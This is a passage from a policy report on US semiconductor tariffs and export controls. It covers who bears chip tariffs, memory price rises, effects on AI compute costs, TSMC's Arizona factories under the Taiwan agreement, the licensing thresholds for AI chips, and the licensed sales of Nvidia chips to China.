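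In *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, Freund used monthly trade data for 50 countries and reached a very different result, finding that foreign exporters absorbed 40% to 50% of the tariff increases. The earlier studies gave every trade flow equal weight, while Freund weighted each by its value. In WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, Freund explains that dominant exporters tend to have high profit margins, so they can cut prices to protect their sales. Exporters with less than about 4% of the market passed on the whole tariff.

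The weighting makes sense for estimating who paid the total bill, but Durante and York raise two reservations in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*. Some of the apparent price cuts may reflect buyers switching to cheaper versions of a product, and a "foreign exporter" in trade statistics may belong to an American company.

Nvidia has little reason to absorb a tariff by cutting its prices while it has more orders than chips, because it can sell to other buyers. Its market dominance and its gross margin, which CCIA puts at 75% in its 2025 financial year, suggest that it could absorb one. Whether it does depends on how much of the demand for its chips is outside the United States.

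The invented example from the first section, in which buyers want 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, illustrates this. Suppose those buyers are American, foreign buyers have the same demand, and factories can make only 200,000 chips. When the United States charges a 25% tariff, the seller's price falls to about $26,700 everywhere, and Americans pay about $33,300 including the tax. American buyers and the seller each bear half of the tax. About 6,700 chips that would have gone to American data centres go abroad instead, and foreign buyers pay 11% less for all of their chips.

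American buyers would bear three-quarters of the tax if foreign demand were three times as large as American demand, but the seller would bear all of it if there were no foreign demand. CCIA's assumption that buyers bear almost 100% is therefore at the upper end of the range. With Freund's average of 53%, CCIA's 15.6% figure would fall to about 8%. Much of the rest of the tax would come out of the profits of Nvidia and other American chip designers, so the country as a whole would save less than data-centre owners would.

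None of these studies can settle the matter for AI chips, since most AI hardware was exempt from the tariffs that they examined.

### Memory prices have already risen more

Data-centre builders have recently faced a cost increase at least as large as the proposed tariff. Prices of random-access memory rose by 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITIF. They have kept rising, though more slowly. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for DRAM, the main type, would rise by 13% to 18% in the third quarter (TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026)). For the fourth quarter, it forecast a further rise of 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15% to 20% for NAND flash, which is used for storage (Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026)).

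TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts DRAM and NAND together at 47% of the capital spending of major cloud companies in 2026 and forecasts 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter alone, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If memory prices overall rose that much, they would add 7% to 9% to total capital spending at the 47% share, about as much as a 25% tariff adds under CSIS's assumptions.

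The first quarter was far worse. If all the memory in a data centre became 90% more expensive and then made up 47% of the hardware bill, the same hardware would cost about 29% more, nearly twice CCIA's figure for the tariff. The comparison is rough because many cloud companies buy under long-term contracts. Yicai reports that almost half of DRAM purchases are now subject to price ceilings.

The big companies did not cut their budgets in response. Fitzgerald shows that the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from over $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October, but because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Part of the overall increase must come from higher memory prices, so it does not prove that the four companies are building more. But it suggests that a cost increase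 of this size would not by itself make the richest buyers cut back, which is consistent with the low 10% figure that CCIA assigns to them. Smaller companies that depend on loans may be less able to cope.

Supply could tighten further. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters, but TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing as manufacturers expand.

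A tariff would add to these costs, and it would grow with memory prices because it is a percentage of a server's value. If higher memory prices raise the price of a server from $300,000 to $375,000, a 25% tariff on it rises from $75,000 to $93,750. Unlike higher memory prices, which affect buyers in every country, an American tariff raises costs only in the United States.

### From a server to a training run

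Developers mostly think of compute as hours of chip time, so the following calculation spreads the cost of the previous section's $300,000 server, which has eight H200 chips, over the hours that the chips work. It assumes that the server lasts four years, its chips are busy 80% of the time, and each server needs $75,000 of storage and networking equipment. The building costs $10 million per megawatt, a figure that CSIS takes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and lasts 15 years. The server draws 12 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tariff is 25%, all the equipment is imported, and the buyer bears the whole tax.

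| Cost per chip-hour | No tariff | 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $1.34 | $1.67 |
| Storage and networking | $0.33 | $0.42 |
| Building | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Electricity | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| **Total** | **$1.96** | **$2.38** |

The tariff raises the cost of an hour of computing by 21%, or by 17% if only 80% of the equipment is imported, as CCIA assumes. Both figures exceed the 15.6% added to construction because the servers wear out long before the building does, and the owner pays the tariff again on each new set. The figures exclude staff, interest and the operator's profit, which would add to the price of an hour and make the percentage increase somewhat smaller.

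*How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, an earlier CSIS commentary, estimates that a 100% tariff on the chips in a server could raise the server's cost by up to 75%. A 100% tariff on the server's whole value would double its price.

A training run that uses 20,000 of these chips for 15 weeks takes about 50 million chip-hours. The 25% tariff would raise the cost of the run from $98 million to $119 million. The final run is only a small part of developers' research spending, so most of the extra cost would fall on experiments.

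Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's 2025 spending, given in the first section, show the effect on a whole company. If all compute had cost 21% more, Anthropic would have spent about $0.9 billion more on training and research and about $0.6 billion more on serving customers. Its total expenses would have risen by 15%.

Costs would take time to rise that much, because the tariff would not apply to chips already in American data centres and developers can rent computing abroad. Cloud companies might still charge more for older chips once new ones became more expensive. A developer with a fixed budget would have to buy less computing. If the price rose 21%, the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 would buy about 18% fewer chip-hours.

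## Whether tariffs move chip production to the United States

The chip tariffs have led companies to pledge new American factories, but so far they have not led to any chip production. TSMC announced its plan to build in the United States in 2020, and its one working factory in Arizona was in full production before Trump's second term. The threat of a broad tariff has probably enlarged the plans for later factories, though subsidies and demand for AI chips have also encouraged expansion.

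### The administration's case

The administration's first argument is about security. The Commerce Department found that radar, missiles, drones and all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure depend on high-performance chips, according to the January proclamation in the Federal Register. An interruption in foreign supply could therefore weaken the armed forces as well as the economy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* reports that the American share of world wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, and attributes the decline to other governments' industrial policies. The department had not released its full findings by late January, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026).

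The other argument is that tariffs give the government bargaining power. Foreign chip makers want American customers, so the government can charge them for access and waive the charge if they build a factory in the United States. The tariff relief that Lutnick promised in September follows this logic.

### What an American factory costs

Chip factories are cheaper and faster to build in Asia than in the United States, and cheaper to run. CSIS estimates that a standard factory for older types of logic chip costs 10% more to build in the United States than in Taiwan and 35% more to run, even after American subsidies. Much of the gap comes from American labour, which costs two to four times as much as labour in Asia. An American factory takes over three years from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than a Taiwanese one.

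Cost figures for TSMC's advanced factory in Arizona are harder to find. CSIS cites Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, as saying that chips cost 50% more to make there, but he said this in 2022, four years after he retired. In July 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. Su was describing what a customer pays, while Chang was describing the manufacturer's costs, so TSMC may be absorbing part of the difference. It can evidently afford to, since *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first Arizona factory was contributing to profits by July 2026.

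Besides money, a shortage of workers is an obstacle to moving chip production to the United States. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) cites a Reuters report that TSMC's finance chief said in July the company faced "physical constraints" in Arizona, including too few construction workers. Ma writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the policy's failure, but CSIS also expects a labour shortage. It estimates that the American chip industry will need nearly 115,000 new employees by 2030 and may fail to fill 67,000 of those jobs.

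### The agreement with Taiwan

Taiwan has negotiated the most detailed terms for avoiding a future chip tariff. They come from a memorandum of understanding that the two sides signed on 15 January 2026, the day after Trump's proclamation. Commerce's summary contains four main terms:

- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment.
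- A Taiwanese company building new chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of Section 232 duties during an approved construction period, and pay a reduced rate on anything above the quota.
- Once the factory is complete, the company may import 1.5 times its new capacity duty-free.

A broader trade agreement followed on 12 February, signed by AIT and TECRO, which serve as unofficial embassies because the United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* commits Taiwan to help its companies invest in American chip production and industrial parks, while the American side seeks land, infrastructure and tax advantages for the parks. It also lets both sides impose new tariffs on national security grounds, so it does not protect Taiwan from a Section 232 tariff. For that protection, Taiwan depends on the January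 memorandum, in which the United States promised it preferential treatment, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

The February agreement had not entered into force by late May, according to the Federal Register. Taiwan's opposition-controlled legislature has to approve it, and BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* warns that fears of "hollowing out" the island's industry could delay approval.

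The investment pledge is loosely defined. NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* reports that Commerce described the credit guarantees as "at least" $250 billion, but the government's official notice in May described them as "up to" $250 billion. Taiwan's Cabinet said that Washington had accepted a "Taiwan model" in which companies follow their own investment plans, according to Taipei Times (2026). If so, a company may be able to invest less than the governments hope without breaking a promise.

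The quotas are also unfinished. Commerce's summary gives no unit for capacity, so it is unclear whether a wafer of simple chips would earn the same allowance as a wafer of AI chips. Taiwan wants a 15% rate on imports above the quota, according to BowerGroupAsia. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026) reports that Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, asked Washington in late May to clarify the quotas. The American notice that week put the memorandum's terms on car parts and timber into effect but did not mention chips.

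### Why relief may leave little tariff to pay

An invented example shows how the quotas would change a company's decision. A Taiwanese foundry sells 100,000 wafers a year to American customers for $20,000 each. A wafer costs $10,000 to make in Taiwan and $13,500 (35% more) in Arizona. The United States charges a 25% tariff, which the foundry pays, and the extra cost of construction is small enough to ignore.

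| | Tariff without relief | Tariff with Taiwan's quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff paid each year during construction | $500 million | nothing |
| Tariff saved by each wafer made in Arizona | $5,000 | $12,500, for the first 40,000 |
| Lowest tariff that makes Arizona worthwhile | 17.5% | 7% |
| Wafers eventually made in Arizona | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Tariff paid each year after construction | nothing | nothing |

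With the quotas, each Arizona wafer saves the foundry $12,500, because it avoids the $5,000 tariff and lets another 1.5 wafers in duty-free. This gives the foundry a much stronger reason to start building, and even a 7% tariff would be enough. But 40,000 Arizona wafers earn a quota of 60,000, which covers all the foundry's remaining sales. Making more in Arizona would add $3,500 a wafer to its costs and save no tariff, so the foundry stops there. American customers would still get 60% of their wafers from Taiwan, so the quotas would only partly address the security argument.

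The foundry also pays no tariff while it builds, because its plans for 40,000 wafers allow it to import 100,000 duty-free. The Treasury therefore collects no tariff revenue from it at any stage. The administration intends this, since it wants the factories more than the revenue, but it means the government has to check that companies carry out their plans.

TSMC could pass much of the tariff's cost on to its customers, who have few alternatives. The tariff would then put less pressure on TSMC to move production to the United States, although customers would have more reason to ask for wafers made in Arizona.

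South Korean companies may get similar relief. In 2025 the United States promised South Korea chip-tariff terms at least as good as those in any later deal covering as much chip trade, according to Thompson Hine (2025). The US government decides which deals qualify, but Taiwan's is an obvious candidate.

### What companies have built

TSMC is the main test of the policy. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Trump gave the total as $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December, but that TSMC told Reuters it had not increased the plan again. The table combines GeekRadar's account of the site with Chen's. The N4 process is two generations older than N2.

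| Arizona factory | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Building finished in 2025, equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not given | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth | Not given | Construction began in December 2026 | No date |

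Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the first Arizona factory in 2026. They are for products such as iPhones, iPads and watches, and are not the accelerators that AI data centres need. The figure alone is not enough to work out what share of Apple's chips come from Arizona. AMD has also tested server processors made at the factory.

Packaging is further behind than chip fabrication. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not announced an opening date or which chips it will package there. Until the plant opens, a crisis that cut off Taiwan would also stop TSMC from finishing the AI chips it makes in Arizona.

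SK hynix had a plant under construction in West Lafayette, Indiana, in late August, according to Ma. The company announced the plant in 2024 as a site for packaging high-bandwidth memory, so the project also predates the current tariffs.

Nvidia announced in April 2025 that Foxconn and Wistron would assemble its AI servers in Texas, but trade figures do not yet show a shift away from imports. The United States imported $143 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the $166 billion of servers it imported from Mexico and Taiwan in all of 2025. Although the two counts may not cover exactly the same goods, any growth in American assembly has not kept up with demand.

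### Tariffs, subsidies and AI demand

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, came before the tariffs. In 2024 the Biden administration offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion for three Arizona factories costing more than $65 billion, according to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Those are the only three with a target date for production. The tariffs may have helped keep them on schedule, but TSMC had decided to build them before the tariffs began.

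TSMC pledged the other $200 billion after Trump returned to office, $100 billion in March 2025 and $100 billion in July 2026. Trump had threatened chip tariffs before the first pledge, and the second came six months after the memorandum with Taiwan. This timing is the best evidence that tariffs have had an effect.

Other causes could explain the timing just as well. TSMC's largest customers are American companies whose spending on data centres has risen sharply, so it needs more factories somewhere. Congress also raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% in July 2025, for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. A company with a site ready in Arizona therefore had good reason to start building in December, regardless of what it expected from tariffs.

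A large expansion was already expected before the tariffs. CSIS cites a projection that American chip capacity will roughly triple by 2032, which would let the country supply nearly 30% of the most advanced logic chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association published that forecast in May 2024, almost a year before the Section 232 investigation into chips began. The tariff threat can account only for investment beyond that forecast, and no study has yet measured this additional investment.

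Tariffs may also not last the many years a factory needs to earn back its cost. If the fifth factory takes three years, it will produce its first chips in late 2029, after Trump's term ends, and a later president could lower the tariff by proclamation. TSMC therefore has reason to announce a large plan now, while the tariff is a threat, and decide later how quickly to carry it out.

### Whether data centres would move abroad

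A broad tariff could bring chip factories to the United States and drive data centres out. A company could, for example, put its servers in Canada and use them from California without paying the tariff.

There is no direct evidence that tariffs are moving data-centre projects abroad, because the January tariff exempts large AI data centres. CCIA's forecast of lost investment counts projects that go abroad together with those that are cancelled or delayed.

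In the previous section's chip-hour calculation, the tariff added 42 cents an hour and electricity cost 15 cents, so a foreign site could pay almost four times the American price for power and still break even. This suggests that the tariff would outweigh most differences in energy prices for a company choosing a location on cost alone.

Developers rarely choose where to build data centres on cost alone. They need a site with enough power available soon, and may need an American export licence to install advanced chips abroad. Some customers require their data to stay in the country. Companies are unlikely to abandon buildings they have already started. Training runs are the easiest work to move because no user is waiting for an answer, so new training sites would probably be the first to be built abroad.

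The risk that data centres will leave depends heavily on the tariff relief. They have little reason to leave if quotas cover most of the chips in imported servers, but the incentive could be close to the full 42 cents if the quotas are small or apply only to bare chips.

CSIS proposes exempting chips for American data centres from tariffs for five years, then phasing tariffs in as domestic factories reach set levels of production. This would protect data centres while they must rely on imports, but it would also remove much of the pressure on chip makers to build in the United States while they are deciding where to put their factories.

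## How US export controls decide which chips need a licence

Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence from BIS to sell the fastest AI chips to China. BIS identifies those chips by their speed and, since 2023, also by their speed relative to their silicon area. Nvidia has repeatedly designed products to fall just below the limits, and BIS has rewritten the limits in response. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for some chips far above the limits, including Nvidia's H200.

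### The test a chip must pass

The limits are in entry 3A090 of the US control list. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain chips covered by 3A090, so an exporter can't avoid the licence by shipping the chips inside a server.

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the January tariff also uses. It is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. According to figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives 36,000, and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives 56,000, so its TPP is 56,000.

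The makers' published speeds give these results:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Category | Application to sell to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | Outside 3A090 | Formula requires none |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 3A090.a | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | 20,912 | 3A090.a | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 3A090.a | Presumed refusal |
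| Nvidia B300 | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 | 3A090.a | Presumed refusal |

The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The H20 and H200 both use a die of 814 square millimetres, but Nvidia removed most of the H20's computing power. The H20's density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, and the H200's is 19.4.

A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

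| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density limits make it harder to evade the controls with many small chips. Suppose a designer divides the H200's die into eight equal chips for the buyer to reconnect in the data centre. Each chip has a TPP of 1,978, but its density is still 19.4, so it needs a licence. Dividing the die into ten would give each chip a TPP of 1,582 and avoid the licence requirement, but the buyer would have to link ten times as many chips, which would slow the system and use more power.

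Chips in 3A090.a face the strictest controls. Those in 3A090.b are just below that level, and an exporter may be able to ship them without a licence after notifying BIS. Chips for consumer products face looser controls, although BIS wants to be notified when a few high-end gaming chips are exported, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to get one, depending on how BIS reviews the application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, it has no default answer. BIS usually applies a presumption of denial to advanced chips for China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

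### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a law covering only exports from the United States would miss most of them. The United States controls them through its foreign direct product rules, which determine whether a foreign-made item is subject to American export law (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

Each rule combines conditions on how a product was made, what it is and, in most cases, where it is going, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out. For an H200 made in Taiwan, the test works like this:

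1. **Production.** The chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory with a major component that is. TSMC uses American chipmaking machines, so its chips meet this condition.
2. **Product.** The chip must belong to a listed category, such as 3A090.
3. **Destination.** The exporter must know that the chip is going to a place the rule covers. Since January 2025 that has meant anywhere in the world.

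A reseller in Singapore needs an American licence to send an H200 to Shanghai, even if neither the reseller nor the chip has ever been in the United States. American law also covers an H200 sent to France, but the exporter does not ordinarily need a licence.

Chinese-designed chips can fall under the same rules. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, which can carry penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

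A foundry's customer may lie about what a chip is for, so BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless the foundry or packaging company overcomes that presumption. One way to do so is to work with a chip designer that BIS has approved, according to the Federal Register. In November 2026 BIS reduced the other options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

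### The 2022 limits and the A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military reasons for the original controls, arguing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was putting vast resources into modernising its armed forces, partly by directing civilian technology to military use. The rule also restricted exports for supercomputers in China, whatever chips they contained.

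Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, then two years old, narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s.

Nvidia needed to change only one of those numbers. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its bandwidth cut to 400 GB/s, and then the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same cut. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

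Slower links between chips matter in training because developers divide a large model among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, though good software can make up for some of the loss. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and reorganised how it split the work among them to compensate for the lower bandwidth.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

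A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the bandwidth condition, so the A800 and H800 needed licences based on their TPP alone. It also introduced performance density and the 3A090.b category.

The 2022 rule also let a Chinese company buy chips outside China through a foreign subsidiary. BIS now required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. It extended the chip controls from China and Macau to all 22 embargoed destinations. BIS also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its Entity List, a register of restricted companies, so foundries needed a licence to supply them.

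Nvidia again designed chips for the Chinese market. Published specifications show how closely they followed the new limits.

| Chip | TPP | Density | What kept it outside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP below 1,600 |

The H20 was the most useful of them for AI. It had only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth was higher, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. A chip generating text often spends more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic, so the H20 was much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP.

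In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, as the company disclosed to investors. BIS did not change its published formula to cover the H20, so a chip can pass the published test and still need a licence. BIS had already added high-bandwidth memory sold on its own to the control list in December 2024.

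### The AI Diffusion Rule

Under these limits, companies in many countries could still buy any number of chips without a licence. Some of those chips could be resold to China or rented to Chinese developers. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS responded with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for 3A090.a chips going anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement for favoured countries.

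| Destination | Treatment of 3A090.a chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Exempt for local and allied companies, which might have to certify that they would not pass the chips on |
| Most other countries | Licence needed, with approval presumed up to a national cap |
| Macau and countries under an arms embargo, including China | Licence needed, with refusal presumed |

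The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s or 22,000 B200s, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS could double the cap for a government that gave security assurances. Smaller buyers outside the embargoed countries could each obtain another 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to 1,700 H200s.

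Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to limit how much of their AI computing power they put abroad. An American company had to keep at least half in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries.

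The rule also restricted exports of AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. A closed model was also exempt if the best open one was more powerful. An H200 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 20,000 of them would take around five months to reach the threshold.

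Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster attribute the decision to protests from industry and American allies over the rule's effects.

The repeal took another 18 months. Until then the rule remained in the regulations, and exporters had to judge how much of it they could safely ignore. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the press release announcing the decision was a rule, according to Pillsbury. In May 2026 BIS had to issue guidance clarifying that one older requirement, the licence for Chinese-owned companies abroad, was still in force (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

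The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and mainly concerns overseas data centres. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's national caps, so nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling or just sent buyers to other suppliers.

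### The January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. BIS had not previously published a memory bandwidth limit for AI processors.

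The exporter must provide certifications and evidence on several points:

- **American supply.** The exports must not delay any of the exporter's orders for advanced chips from customers in the United States. They must also not divert foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced generation for American users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States.
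- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment there, to confirm that the chips match their description.
- **Customers.** The chips must not go to military users or companies on the Entity List, and those users must not have remote access to them. The buyer needs procedures for screening its own customers and must have physical security at the site.
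- **Remote users.** The exporter must list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud provider may not pass on models trained on the chips to users missing from the application unless BIS agrees.

Meeting these conditions only earns an application a proper review. BIS and other agencies can still refuse it.

The volume condition makes it hard for Nvidia to repeat its earlier strategy of designing chips only for China, because such a chip would have no American sales and therefore no allowance. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The count begins when the product first ships, so the allowance doesn't shrink when American buyers move on to newer chips.

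The supply condition protects foundry capacity but not high-bandwidth memory, which has been scarcer. An exporter may not let its Chinese sales delay its own American orders, but it could still fill those Chinese sales using memory that a rival American chip designer needed.

The conditions on customers will probably be even harder to enforce. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before it leaves the country, but checking what happens afterwards depends largely on information from the Chinese buyer. BIS intends to check the certifications routinely, using methods it considers appropriate.

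Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States and incur the 25% tariff (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by arguing that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that access to large numbers of H200s could significantly improve China's ability to build leading models, because its own factories can't make enough AI chips.

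### How wide a gap the limits create

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how much slower the fastest exportable Nvidia GPU was, under successive rules, than the B300, the fastest GPU in their data. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025, mostly from Nvidia's documents and otherwise from online databases. They checked each GPU's TPP, density and chip-to-chip bandwidth against the limits, then divided the B300's TPP by that of the fastest GPU Nvidia could export.

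Under the 2022 rule, the B300 was 3.54 times as fast as the best chip that could be exported. The ratio was 23.6 under the later limits, which the study dates to 2025, although BIS introduced the main ones in 2023. It fell back to 3.54 after the United States agreed to allow H200 exports. The first and last figures match because the H800 and the H200 are both versions of the H100 and have the same TPP.

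The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure used. The table compares the B300 with each exportable chip. The figures for TPP and TPP per dollar are the study's calculations, and the other two rows come from published specifications.

| B300's advantage | Over the H20 | Over the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| Speed at 8 bits | 15.2 times | 2.3 times |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 times | 2.57 times |
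| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |

The TPP figures are the largest because they use the B300's 4-bit speed, and neither of the other chips has a 4-bit mode. The second row is a better guide for training at 8 or 16 bits. TPP per dollar is more relevant for a buyer with a fixed budget and no limit on the number of chips, but Nvidia rarely publishes prices, and the researchers had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their price analysis. All of these figures are theoretical peaks, which chips rarely reach in practice.

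A fixed limit becomes stricter as unrestricted chips improve. The study found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, if a limit matched the best chip when it was set, the best chip five years later would be 11 times as fast as the limit. BIS would have to keep raising its limits to keep the gap from growing.

The calculation also assumes that the controls work and that buyers can't get comparable chips elsewhere. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap can last. They cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is limited because Samuel Slater built spinning machines in Rhode Island from his memory of English mills, whereas a modern chip factory depends on equipment that only a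 few companies know how to make.

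## Licensed chip sales to China and the 25% levy on them

Since August 2025 the Trump administration has twice agreed to let Nvidia sell slower AI chips to China in return for a share of the money, first 15% for the H20 and then 25% for the much faster H200. Few chips have reached mainland China under either deal, mainly because the Chinese government has restricted imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and has since stopped shipping them.

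### The H20 ban and the 15% share

The US government began to require a licence for H20 sales to China in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, because the chip was made for China and had few other buyers.

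In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips, and said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

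The deal can't have raised much money. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025. Even if all of them were licensed sales to China, a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

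### The decision to allow the H200

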